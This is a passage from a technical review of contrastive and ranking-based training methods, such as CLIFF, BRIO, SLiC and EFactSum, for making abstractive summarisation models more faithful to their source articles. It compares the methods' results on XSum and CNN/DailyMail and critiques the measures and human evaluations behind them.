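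Adding entity swaps to the low-confidence summaries raised QuestEval slightly, to 33.40 on XSum and 51.32 on CNN/DailyMail. The combination makes sense because swaps add intrinsic errors, which the confidence rule is not designed to find.

Cao and Wang also tried a version with no constructed errors, which used the summaries of other articles in the same training batch as negative examples. This did little on XSum, where the QuestEval score was 33.18, but on CNN/DailyMail it raised BART's FactCC score to 52.18, above every version that used a single kind of constructed error. The pattern was stronger with PEGASUS. Its FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail was 44.44 after ordinary training, 53.73 with low-confidence negative examples and 51.81 with summaries of other articles, so most of the gain there cannot have come from training on realistic errors.

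### What the human judges found

Three judges compared BART summaries from four methods with those from maximum-likelihood training, on 100 articles per dataset. The four methods were two versions of CLIFF, unlikelihood training with mask-and-fill negatives, and a method that leaves the model unchanged and picks the beam search candidate with the best FactCC score. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judges preferred the method and the percentage in which they preferred the likelihood-trained model. The rest were ties.

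| | More / less factual, XSum | More / less informative, XSum | More / less factual, CNN/DailyMail | More / less informative, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF, low-confidence negatives | 31.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 | 15.7 / 8.7 |
| CLIFF, summaries of other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 20.7 / 2.3 | 17.3 / 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 26.3 / 11.7 | 6.3 / 13.0 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 18.0 / 11.0 |
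| Picking by FactCC | 23.7 / 4.7 | 3.3 / 12.3 | 4.7 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 11.3 |

On XSum, the judges rated CLIFF's summaries more factual than those from maximum-likelihood training over four times as often as they rated them less factual. This is a much clearer result than the quarter-point difference on QuestEval. They also reported that CLIFF replaced mistakes with the right information more often than unlikelihood training or picking by FactCC did.

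The result for informativeness is less favourable than the paper suggests. Cao and Wang write that XSum summaries from CLIFF with low-confidence negatives were more often rated as more informative, but in their figures it won 8.7% of comparisons with maximum likelihood and lost 13.0%. Their claim is true only relative to the other three methods, which won even less often. On CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF won more comparisons on informativeness than it lost.

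The judging procedure may have made all four methods look better than they were. Judges saw the likelihood-trained model's summary with its errors already highlighted, but had to find the errors in the other summaries themselves. Comparisons among the four methods are more reliable, because the highlighting affected them all equally. In those comparisons, realistic errors helped on XSum, where CLIFF with low-confidence negatives clearly beat CLIFF with summaries of other articles as negatives. On CNN/DailyMail, the two performed similarly.

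Choosing summaries by their FactCC score also did well on XSum, considering that it requires no new training. Judges preferred its summaries on factuality in 23.7% of comparisons and rated them worse in only 4.7%. The FactCC score rose to 38.45, but this is weak evidence because the summaries were chosen by that score, and QuestEval fell slightly. Cao and Wang found that the method sometimes chose summaries with peculiar words that happened to score well.

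### Why unlikelihood training did worse

Unlikelihood training can use the same negative examples as CLIFF, so it is the natural comparison for CLIFF's loss. Cao and Wang tested a version that penalises every token in a negative example. They trained BART with each loss on seven kinds of negative example and two datasets. CLIFF had the higher QuestEval score in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Unlikelihood training also gave erratic results. With low-confidence negatives on XSum, it lowered QuestEval to 32.01, below the score for ordinary training, and ROUGE-L to 32.04.

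Cao and Wang attribute CLIFF's advantage to comparing correct and incorrect summaries. Another possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every word of an incorrect summary, including the words that are right. In warehouse summary B, only "Bradford" is wrong, and it adds 0.94 to the penalty. The other eight words have a combined log-probability of -5.0. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.54, and together they add about 6.1. Most of the penalty therefore falls on words that B shares with the correct summary, while the maximum-likelihood loss pushes the probability of those same words up. CLIFF's loss avoids this conflict because the words A and B share cannot help distinguish them.

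If that is the explanation, a loss that acts on probabilities should also work well as long as it spares the correct words. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, tested something close to this. Their decoder loss makes the word in the reference likelier than the word that replaced it, by a margin η:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \eta + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\bigl(\log p(b_i) - \log p(a_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

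Here *R* is the set of positions where the negative example differs from the reference, and *a_i* and *b_i* are the words at position *i* in the reference and the negative example. For A and B, which differ only in the last word, the loss is the same as the ranking loss of Zhao and colleagues.

Averaging this loss over all words, as is usual, made training unstable. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised QAGS, a question-answering measure of faithfulness, from 70.15 to 71.57. Restricting the loss to the replaced words raised the score to 73.22.

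### Later tests of CLIFF

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, retrained CLIFF with three random seeds and confirmed the small gain on XSum. With BART, QuestEval rose from 32.94 to 33.32, far more than it varied between seeds, and ROUGE-L again fell by about a point. On CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval rose by 0.08 with BART and 0.01 with PEGASUS.

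They also used PEGASUS to compare CLIFF with two alternatives. One filtered out training examples whose references contain unsupported names. The other kept the ordinary model and changed how it searches for a summary.

| | QuestEval, XSum | ROUGE-L, XSum | QuestEval, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 32.94 | 36.36 | 51.44 | 37.08 |
| CLIFF | 33.27 | 35.86 | 51.45 | 37.06 |
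| Filtering | 33.49 | 34.89 | 51.86 | 36.69 |
| Different search | 34.11 | 35.29 | 52.60 | 37.52 |

Both alternatives scored higher than CLIFF on QuestEval. On XSum, however, filtering lowered ROUGE-L more, and its QuestEval score varied between seeds by about as much as its lead over CLIFF.

Song and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an article contradicts something a model learned in pretraining. They took articles that mention, say, Daniel Radcliffe, replaced the name throughout with Rupert Grint, and checked whether the model followed the change. In one set of XSum tests, the probability that the likelihood-trained model gave to the name in the article was, on average, 0.73 lower for altered articles than for the originals. With CLIFF the drop was still 0.73, and with filtering it was 0.68. CLIFF's negative examples evidently did not train the model to follow the article over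 what it had learned in pretraining. Song and colleagues propose adding altered articles to the training data, which cut the drop to 0.13.

Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, examined whether CLIFF's summaries copied more from the source. CLIFF scored higher than ordinary training on plain FactCC on both datasets, though by only 0.2 points on XSum. On a version of FactCC that gives credit for original wording, it scored lower on both, by 2.4 points on one and 0.8 on the other. At least part of the measured gain may therefore come from more copying.

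Human ratings of summaries of 100 XSum articles, collected for *FactPEGASUS*, give an idea of how much hallucination remained. Raters judged 24.7% of the summaries from a small version of BART to be faithful, compared with 29.3% with CLIFF.

### A contrastive method without negative examples

The surprisingly good results from unrelated summaries raise the question of whether negative examples are needed at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used none in *Sequence Level Contrastive Learning for Text Summarization*. Their method, SeqCo, treats an article, its reference summary and a model-generated summary as three versions of the same meaning, and trains the model to make its representations of two of the three similar.

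A model could minimise such a loss by giving every text the same representation. To prevent this, SeqCo compares the network's representations with those of a slowly changing copy. The loss trains only the network. After each training step, each weight in the copy is set to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the network's corresponding weight.

SeqCo raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.10 to 45.02 on CNN/DailyMail and from 45.35 to 45.65 on XSum. Xu and colleagues also had people rank the summaries of 100 articles per dataset by faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail, the average rank improved from 2.62 for BART to 2.42 for the best version of SeqCo, where 1 is best. On *New York Times* articles, it improved from 2.68 to 2.39. The share of word pairs in the CNN/DailyMail summaries that didn't appear in the articles rose from 11% to 15%, so more copying doesn't explain these results.

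On XSum the raters found no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the summaries were too short for raters to tell apart, although CLIFF's judges did see differences in summaries of the same length. Another possible explanation is that SeqCo taught the model to stay with the article's main content. That would prevent some errors, but it would not train the model to avoid adding a plausible first name or date, the most common kind of error on XSum. SeqCo also pulls the references towards the article, and XSum's references often contain such details.

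### Aiming at particular errors

Other groups chose the errors more carefully. Liu and colleagues argued that summaries can contain errors beyond wrong names and numbers. Their method, CO2Sum, deletes pieces of a reference summary and uses a language model to find a short fragment that still predicts the next part of the article well. It treats the words in that fragment as the important facts and replaces them with similar words from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, this gave a QAGS score of 72.82 with the decoder loss, compared with 72.17 for replacing names and 70.72 for replacing words at random.

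Smaller changes made better negative examples. Replacing 15% of a summary's words raised QAGS from 70.15 to 73.22, but replacing 40% lowered it to 69.79. The model can easily reject a heavily damaged summary, and the loss mostly penalises harmless words.

The full CO2Sum method also trains the encoder, the part of the network that reads the article, to make an article's representation closer to that of its reference summary than to that of a damaged one. With both losses, QAGS reached 73.87 on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, QAGS rose only slightly, from 13.19 to 13.48, and ROUGE-1 fell from 43.80 to 40.66, a much larger drop than CLIFF's. Liu and colleagues did not have people judge the summaries.

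In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied summaries of conversations, where summarisers often confuse who said or did what. They listed the common types of error and made negative examples for several of them. For instance, they swapped nouns in a reference to imitate confusion between people, and summarised conversations with the numbers hidden to produce wrong dates and quantities. Their contrastive loss resembles CLIFF's. Another loss trains the model to predict whether two words in the conversation come from the same speaker.

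Annotators checked summaries of 100 chat conversations without knowing which model had written them:

| | Faithfulness (1 to 10), ordinary training | Faithfulness, ConFiT | Summaries naming the wrong person, ordinary training | Summaries naming the wrong person, ConFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.54 | 7.25 | 37% | 17% |
| PEGASUS | 6.26 | 6.77 | 25% | 18% |
| T5 | 5.42 | 6.92 | 46% | 13% |

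These are the largest improvements that any of the 2021 methods reported, but they are hard to credit to the contrastive loss. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop in wrong names mainly to the speaker loss. They also counted missing information as an error, so a more complete summary could earn a higher faithfulness score. Six of the seven annotators had co-written the paper. On 20 meeting transcripts, the faithfulness scores rose for all three models, but some error counts rose and others fell.

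### Correcting the references as well

*FactPEGASUS* combines a contrastive loss with a program that repairs the references, which the methods described so far leave unchanged. If a name in a reference does not occur in the article, the program looks for a shorter form that does, so "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta" when the article gives only the surname. If it finds none, it deletes the name and any words that depend on it. The repairs can make sentences ungrammatical, and they remove true details along with false ones.

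The contrastive loss then compares each summary with the article, rather than with other summaries as CLIFF does. It pulls the reference's representation towards the article's and pushes away those of copies with the wrong names. The model is also first pretrained to produce sentences that are both important to a text and consistent with the rest of it.

*FactPEGASUS* gives the clearest evidence of what contrast adds because it tests these parts separately. The four versions compared below on XSum all have the same pretraining. The error rate is the percentage of summaries in which an entailment-based classifier found an error.

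| Fine-tuning on XSum | Error rate | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 59.3% | 24.94 | 32.99 |
| With the contrastive loss | 57.6% | 25.26 | 32.14 |
| With corrected references | 39.0% | 33.79 | 31.19 |
| With both | 38.9% | 34.17 | 31.17 |

Correcting the references removed about a third of the errors. The contrastive loss lowered the error rate by 1.7 percentage points by itself, but by almost nothing once the references were clean. Starting from ordinary pretraining gave nearly the same pattern. Human raters judged 39.7% of the full method's XSum summaries faithful, significantly more than CLIFF's 29.3%. They judged 58.7% of its summaries informative, against 63.0% of CLIFF's, but that difference was not significant.

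The classifier and FactCC may both be biased towards corrected references, since a summary with fewer names has fewer chances for error. Even so, the results are consistent with earlier evidence that XSum's extrinsic errors come largely from imitating reference summaries.

The contrastive loss contributed more on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. The error rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 46.8%. Neither corrected references nor the contrastive loss alone changed it by more than 0.1 percentage points, but together they lowered it to 44.6%.

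## 2021 to 2023: ranking a model's own summaries, first by word overlap and then by faithfulness

A program can easily insert errors into a reference summary, but a summariser might never make those errors. On XSum, the most useful negative examples Cao and Wang tried were summaries written by BART. From 2021, several groups stopped constructing errors and instead had a model write several candidate summaries of each article, scored the candidates, and trained the model to give the better ones a higher probability. At first they scored candidates by their resemblance to the reference summary, usually with ROUGE. This made summaries less faithful on the available measures, and in 2023 researchers began to rank candidates by faithfulness instead.

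### From constructed errors to candidate summaries

The simplest version compares the reference with one summary from the model. Sun and Li (2021), in *Alleviating Exposure Bias via Contrastive Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, call these the gold and silver summaries. They score each by its length-adjusted log-probability and penalise the model unless the gold summary outscores the silver one by a set margin. They keep the maximum-likelihood loss as a second term.

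The gains were small. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.17 to 44.53, but further training with maximum likelihood alone had already raised it to 44.39. The results depended heavily on the margin. They also varied between computers, because tiny rounding differences changed the silver summaries.

Sun and Li wanted to prevent invented facts, among other errors, but they measured only ROUGE. They also assumed that the reference is always better than the model's summary. More than three-quarters of XSum's references contain something the article does not support, so their loss must sometimes favour an unfaithful reference over a more faithful summary.

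Other methods compare candidate summaries with each other. In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) used BART to generate 16 candidates for each CNN/DailyMail article with diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and pushes them towards different wordings. Always picking the candidate with the best ROUGE score would have given an average ROUGE-1 of 54.36, compared with 33.17 for the worst candidate and 43.98 for a random one. BART's ordinary output scored 44.39, barely better than a random pick, so BART could generate summaries that scored much higher than the ones it returned.

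To find the better candidates, Liu and Liu trained a second network, RoBERTa, to score each candidate by how similar its representation is to the article's. They used a ranking loss so that these scores would order the candidates as ROUGE does. Once trained, RoBERTa needs no reference summary, so it can choose among summaries of new articles. This raised ROUGE-1 to 46.67 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 47.10 to 47.61 on XSum, where the one-sentence candidates differ less from each other. The procedure doesn't train the summariser, and every new article requires generating several candidates and scoring them with a second model.

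### BRIO: teaching the summariser to rank

BRIO trains the summariser to rank the candidates itself. Liu and colleagues first tested how well BART could already do this. For each CNN/DailyMail article, they took the best and worst of BART's candidates by ROUGE, which averaged ROUGE-1 scores of 53.99 and 33.48. Despite this gap, BART gave the better candidate a higher probability only 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training with BRIO, the figure was 79.63%.

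BRIO uses a listwise ranking loss, which covers every pair in a list of candidates. If *S*₁ is the candidate with the highest ROUGE score, *S*₂ the next and so on, the loss is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\max\bigl(0,\ f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\lambda\bigr), \qquad f(S)=\frac{\log p(S\mid x)}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

The score *f* is the log-probability of a summary divided by a power of its length |*S*|, because longer summaries have lower total log-probabilities. The margin λ is the amount by which each candidate's score should exceed the score of the candidate ranked just below it. The required difference grows with the distance in rank.

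Suppose λ is 0.1 and three candidates, from best to worst, have scores of -0.60, -0.55 and -0.70. The first should lead the second by 0.1 but trails it by 0.05, which adds 0.15 to the loss. The first should also lead the third by 0.2 but leads by only 0.1, which adds 0.1. The second leads the third by 0.15, more than the required 0.1, so that pair adds nothing. The total loss is 0.25, and training reduces it mainly by raising the first candidate's score.

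Liu and colleagues multiply the ranking loss by a weight and add it to the maximum-likelihood loss. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 was 44.29 for BART, 46.01 with a weight of 1 and 47.78 with a weight of 100, but fell to 46.83 with a weight of 1,000. With the ranking loss alone, the model could still rank candidate summaries but could no longer write them, because that loss depends only on the total score of each summary, while writing depends on the probability of each next word. On XSum, BRIO raised the ROUGE-1 score of PEGASUS from 47.46 to 49.07.

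The training also changed how the model responded to a wider search. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score to 42.79 but raised BRIO's to 48.23. One would expect this if BRIO's probabilities follow ROUGE more closely, because a wider search then finds more good candidates without picking the bad ones.

BRIO removed an error that BART had learned from its references. Some CNN/DailyMail references contain the words "click here", left over from a link on the website. The phrase appeared in 96 of BART's summaries of test articles and in none of BRIO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so training made them less likely. Ranking by ROUGE would not discourage an invented first name in the same way if the reference contained the same name.

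BRIO's summaries also departed further from the article's wording than BART's did. On CNN/DailyMail, 24% of the word pairs in BRIO's summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the reference summaries.

### SLiC: a general recipe

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and tested its parts separately. It adds a calibration stage after ordinary training:

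1. Fine-tune a model on the reference summaries by maximum likelihood.
2. Have the model write several candidate summaries of each training article.
3. Score every candidate.
4. Continue training with a loss that compares the candidates and a regulariser, which is a second term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state.

The model writes all the candidates before calibration begins. This makes SLiC cheaper than reinforcement learning, which needs new samples throughout training.

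Zhao and colleagues scored each candidate by its similarity to the reference in the model's own internal representations, matching spans of one to eight tokens. This worked about as well as ROUGE. It also shares ROUGE's main weakness, which is that a candidate can score higher by matching a detail that is in the reference but not in the article.

Zhao and colleagues compared four losses on four summarisation datasets, and the pairwise ranking loss from the warehouse example worked best. SLiC applies this loss to two candidates picked at random. The table gives the average improvement over the fine-tuned model in a score that combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

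| Loss | How it uses the scores | Improvement in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking | Orders two candidates, with a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Pairwise margin | Orders two candidates, with a larger margin for a larger difference in score | 3.63% |
| Listwise ranking, as in BRIO | Orders the whole list | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | Raises the average score of the candidates, weighted by probability | 3.47% |

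All four losses helped by similar amounts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the gaps between their scores.

In a separate comparison, about 85% of the improvement remained without the regulariser. By contrast, in BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could not generate summaries at all. The two experiments used different losses and settings, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

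Calibration helped models of every size from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and the gain did not clearly shrink as models grew. The gain varied by dataset. With the largest model, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum.

### What ranking by ROUGE did to faithfulness

BRIO and SLiC improve scores on ROUGE and similar measures, which compare a summary with the reference, not with the article. In 2023, Dixit and colleagues found that BRIO was less faithful than the same kind of model with ordinary training. On CNN/DailyMail, BART had a FactCC score of 49.07 and BRIO had 30.35. On XSum, PEGASUS had 24.33 and BRIO had 21.47.

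FactCC makes mistakes, but a second classifier, DAE, gave results that agreed with FactCC's. DAE estimates whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in a summary, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The DAE error score rose from 0.049 to 0.093 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.426 to 0.452 on XSum.

The ranking loss had made the model's probabilities follow ROUGE, as designed. The effect of a sequence-level loss depends on the metric used to rank the summaries. In the warehouse example, ROUGE ranks summary B, which has the wrong city, above the faithful summary C, "Blaze wrecks Leeds furniture warehouse". Suppose the model gives C a log-probability of -8.0 and B, as before, -5.5. With ROUGE as the ranking metric, B already leads by more than the margin of 1, so the pairwise loss is zero and training does not change the model's preference for B. Ranking by an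 entailment score instead puts C first, so the loss is 1 + 8.0 - 5.5 = 3.5, and training raises C's probability and lowers B's.

Faithfulness may have fallen because BRIO's summaries rephrase more, which gives the model more chances to make errors. BRIO more than doubled the share of new word pairs in CNN/DailyMail summaries, and faithfulness fell further there than on XSum. FactCC may also have counted some faithful rephrasing as error. Another possible reason is that candidates score higher on ROUGE when they correctly guess an unsupported detail in the reference, so the loss rewards guessing. This explanation fits less well, because such details are most common in XSum, where the fall was smaller.

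### EFactSum: selecting by FactCC and ROUGE together

Dixit and colleagues kept BRIO's loss but changed the candidate summaries and the ranking. Their method, EFactSum, takes six candidates per article from models trained by maximum likelihood and by CLIFF. They included CLIFF because ordinary models produced too many unfaithful candidates.

FactCC first classifies the candidates as faithful or unfaithful. EFactSum keeps the faithful candidates with the highest ROUGE scores and an equal number of unfaithful candidates with the lowest. The model then learns to rank the first set above the second. The preferred summaries score higher on both faithfulness and ROUGE, so training does not require trading one for the other. EFactSum discards any training article with fewer than two candidates of either kind.

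| | ROUGE-L, XSum | FactCC, XSum | DAE error, XSum | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | FactCC, CNN/DailyMail | DAE error, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 39.26 | 24.33 | 0.426 | 39.41 | 49.07 | 0.049 |
| BRIO | 40.13 | 21.47 | 0.452 | 44.02 | 30.35 | 0.093 |
| CLIFF | 38.27 | 24.54 | 0.386 | 40.72 | 51.84 | 0.047 |
| EFactSum | 39.45 | 30.48 | 0.417 | 40.92 | 60.74 | 0.041 |

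EFactSum raised FactCC to 30.48 on XSum and 60.74 on CNN/DailyMail, and ROUGE-L rose slightly. EFactSum also used FactCC to select its training examples, so DAE is the fairer test. DAE supports the result on CNN/DailyMail, where the error score was about a sixth lower than after ordinary training. On XSum the error score fell by only 2%, and CLIFF did better.

Two further experiments on XSum show what the selection contributes. When Dixit and colleagues ranked all the candidates by FactCC, without choosing a balanced set, FactCC reached only 26.38 and ROUGE-L fell to 38.32. Choosing a balanced set by FactCC alone raised FactCC to 29.83, almost as high as with the full method, but ROUGE-L was still only 38.34. The balanced set therefore accounts for most of the gain in FactCC, and using ROUGE in the selection kept ROUGE from falling.

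EFactSum's summaries departed further from the articles' wording than those from ordinary training, so more copying does not appear to explain the gain. On the version of FactCC that gives credit for original wording, EFactSum gained 5.3 points with BART and 4.5 with PEGASUS.

EFactSum's sample summaries give reason for some caution. In one, the model trained by maximum likelihood wrote that the number of migrants arriving on Lesbos had halved in the past week. EFactSum wrote that it had halved since the European Union's deal with Turkey, which Dixit and colleagues present as a correction. But in the extract they print from the article, arrivals fell from more than 5,000 a day to just four on a recent Monday, which is far more than a halving. They acknowledge that they did not work on errors in numbers.

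Training took three times as long as with maximum likelihood, and that does not include the time needed to write and score the candidates.

### The same loss with three rankings

In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether it matters how candidate summaries are ranked. They trained three versions of the same model with BRIO's loss, each on 1,000 articles from the dataset. One version ranked candidates by ROUGE, another by DAE and the third by BARTScore, which is the log-probability that a separate BART model assigns to a summary given the article.

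An expert annotator then judged the faithfulness of summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 200 XSum articles. The annotator also rated relevance from 1 to 5, meaning how well a summary kept to the important information.

| Ranking by | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, XSum | Relevance, XSum | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
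| ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 45.75 | 38% | 3.25 | 47.28 |
| BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 41.07 | 51% | 3.50 | 41.85 |
| DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 42.20 | 50% | 3.29 | 44.38 |

Ranking summaries by faithfulness instead of word overlap in the loss, and changing the measure used to decide when to stop training to match, nearly eliminated unfaithful summaries on CNN/DailyMail with no other changes. On XSum, half of the summaries were still unfaithful. This may be partly because a ranking loss can only teach a model to prefer the least bad candidate when none of its candidates for an article is faithful.

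ROUGE-1 fell by three to five and a half points. Despite this large drop, the annotator's relevance ratings fell only a little on CNN/DailyMail and rose a little on XSum. But Chern and colleagues relied on one annotator, and a model that copied whole sentences from the article would also look almost perfectly faithful. BARTScore probably encourages copying, since a model tends to assign a high probability to a sentence that is already in its input.

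Human judgement confirms that ranking by ROUGE is worse for faithfulness than ranking by a faithfulness measure. The human comparison did not include a model trained only by maximum likelihood, so the evidence that ranking by ROUGE is also worse than no ranking comes from the automatic measures FactCC and DAE.

### Ranking by entailment

Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, kept SLiC's recipe and pairwise loss but ranked candidates by entailment score. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to estimate whether a summary follows from its article, then used it to score candidates from a 500-million-parameter summariser.

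One example comes from an article about a woman who was injured by cheetahs at a game park in South Africa and survived by playing dead. Before calibration, the summariser wrote that a cheetah had mauled her to death and that she had received a six-figure sum. After calibration, it wrote that she had suffered injuries in the enclosure and had "played dead".

The table compares the fine-tuned model to the most strongly calibrated model on each of five datasets. The datasets cover news articles, internet forums (ForumSum), Reddit stories (RedditTIFU) and chats (SAMSum). "Entailed" is the percentage of summaries that follow from their source, according to the same classifier that ranked the candidates.

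| | Entailed, before / after | ROUGE-1, before / after | Words found in the source, before / after | Average length, before / after | Repeated words, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 53.0% / 81.2% | 44.7 / 39.5 | 73% / 83% | 16.9 / 18.1 | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ForumSum | 71.7% / 82.1% | 39.8 / 38.5 | 84% / 89% | 25.0 / 43.3 | 6.4% / 19.1% |
| SAMSum | 86.7% / 96.1% | 54.5 / 48.9 | 79% / 81% | 18.9 / 29.1 | 1.7% / 4.1% |
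| RedditTIFU | 81.2% / 89.4% | 30.2 / 27.3 | 89% / 94% | 16.3 / 23.8 | 1.8% / 7.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 87.4% / 89.5% | 44.3 / 42.4 | 99% / 99% | 57.1 / 68.7 | 3.9% / 18.5% |

On XSum, the share of entailed summaries rose by 28 percentage points, much more than on any other dataset. ROUGE-1 fell by about five points, and more of the summaries' words came from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of entailed summaries rose by only two points, partly because nearly all the candidates already had high entailment scores, which left few bad examples to learn from.

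In other cases, the summaries grew longer and more repetitive. Zablotskaia and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to get slightly higher entailment scores, and that sharp increases in length often came from repeated sentences. Repeating a supported sentence adds no unsupported content, so it should not lower the entailment score.

To discourage this, they multiplied each candidate's log-probability in the loss by

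$$1-\left|1-\frac{\text{length of candidate}}{\text{length of reference}}\right|$$

and by an adjustable weight. The factor is 1 for a candidate as long as the reference and 0 for one twice as long. A candidate of the right length therefore has the most influence on training, and one that is twice as long as the reference has none.

Weaker calibration can also avoid much of the damage. On SAMSum, a milder setting raised the entailed share from 86.7% to 91.5%, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 54.5 and the summaries grew by less than one word on average. On XSum, the mildest setting did not lower ROUGE but raised the entailed share by only four points. Most of the large gain on XSum therefore came with lower ROUGE, though some of that drop may have occurred because fewer invented details matched the references.

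The same classifier ranked the candidates and graded the results, so the human evaluation matters more here than the entailment scores. For 100 documents from each dataset, three crowd workers rated each summary's overall quality and judged whether the document supported everything in it. Zablotskaia and colleagues report that the calibrated models' summaries were more faithful and of higher quality.

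A faithfulness score can also be used to choose among finished summaries, as SimCLS does with a RoBERTa scorer trained on ROUGE. *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, by Zeng, Yin and colleagues, trained a scorer alongside BART and used it to choose among summaries from diverse beam search. Scores on FEQA, a question-answering measure of faithfulness, rose from 18.06 to 41.92 on CNN/DailyMail and from 29.13 to 30.26 on XSum. The larger gain is hard to interpret because ordinary BART's FEQA score was lower on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, whereas human judges have found near-copies from CNN/DailyMail models more faithful than XSum summaries.

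### Language models as judges

Later work replaced fixed measures such as ROUGE and FactCC with scores from language models. These methods are mostly meant to improve summaries in general, and only some of the studies checked faithfulness.

*GECSum* (Xie, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) uses the summariser itself to score candidate summaries. It gives the summariser a candidate as input and measures the probability the summariser assigns to the reference as output. A candidate that covers the same points as the reference makes the reference easier to predict, even if the wording differs. *GECSum* uses the same ranking loss as BRIO and adds a term that trains the model to imitate its best candidate.

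Three graduates compared GECSum's summaries with those from ordinary training on 50 articles from each dataset. On average, they judged GECSum's summary more faithful for 30.0 of the 50 XSum articles and 25.9 of the 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, a modest preference on XSum and almost none on CNN/DailyMail. Ranking by resemblance to the reference evidently does not always harm faithfulness, but GECSum's score probably does little to penalise a candidate that covers the reference's points and then adds an invention. Xie and colleagues did not set out to reduce hallucination, and warn that their summaries may still contain it. They also report that training is slow because the model keeps writing new candidates, and needs a lot of memory because the model has to process all 16 candidates for an article together.

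Large language models can judge candidates without any reference. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) first trained BART on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, then trained it further with BRIO's loss on at most about 1,000 articles, with eight candidates for each. One judge, GPTScore, averages the log-probabilities that a large language model assigns to a candidate's words. Another, GPTRank, prompts the language model to write an evaluation of the candidates and then rank them.

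Training BART to rank summaries by GPTScore raised its own average GPTScore more than maximum-likelihood training did. BART averaged -0.79 after training on the original CNN/DailyMail references, -0.42 after maximum-likelihood training on the large model's summaries and -0.32 after training with the ranking loss. The large model's own summaries averaged -0.27. Human experts rated the best version of BART as at least equal to GPT-3.5 on half of the articles, compared with 4% for BART trained on the original references. Part of that improvement must come from using the large model's summaries as references, since maximum-likelihood training on them also helped.

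The judges were less reliable when the summaries were close in quality. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of a BART model trained on GPT-4's rankings to its own, while GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summaries. Liu and colleagues found that the language models' judgements did not match those of human experts in such close comparisons. A ranking loss needs these comparisons because candidates from one model are often similar.

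Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, also object that such judges rank inconsistently. They use a language model only to break each candidate into short statements of fact. A program then groups statements with the same meaning. Each statement gets one point for every statement in its group, so information that many candidates include counts for more. A candidate's score is the total of its statements' points divided by the square root of the candidate's length.

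Wang and colleagues trained BART on summaries that nine large language models wrote of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, and tested it against new human-written references for 54 articles. Over five runs, average ROUGE-1 was 43.8 with maximum likelihood alone, 43.2 when ROUGE ranked the candidates, 43.8 when a language model ranked them (GPTRank) and 44.8 with SCURank. With candidates of this quality, only SCURank improved on maximum likelihood alone by this measure, by about one point on a small test set. SCURank scores summaries without using the article, so an error that several of the nine models share would raise the rank of a summary containing it.

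## 2023: which contrasts teach faithfulness, and what they cost in relevance

Cao and Wang had compared several ways of making negative examples. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a related choice, which is which summaries a model should compare when it has many good and bad ones of the same document. They kept the training method fixed and varied only this choice. They also measured how each choice affected relevance, meaning how well a summary covers the content of the reference.

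### Four candidates out of 66

The experiment used three collections of long documents. The clinical collection pairs the notes from a hospital stay with a doctor's account of the stay. The chemical and biomedical collections pair research papers with their abstracts. Adams and colleagues first trained PRIMERA, a summariser for long texts, by maximum likelihood. They then trained it further, adding a contrastive loss like CLIFF's to the maximum-likelihood loss.

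Each training document had a pool of 66 candidates. A program made 60 negative examples from the reference by filling in blanks or swapping names, technical terms and numbers. Some were lightly corrupted and others heavily. The other six candidates counted as correct: the reference itself and five paraphrases of it that GPT-3 wrote.

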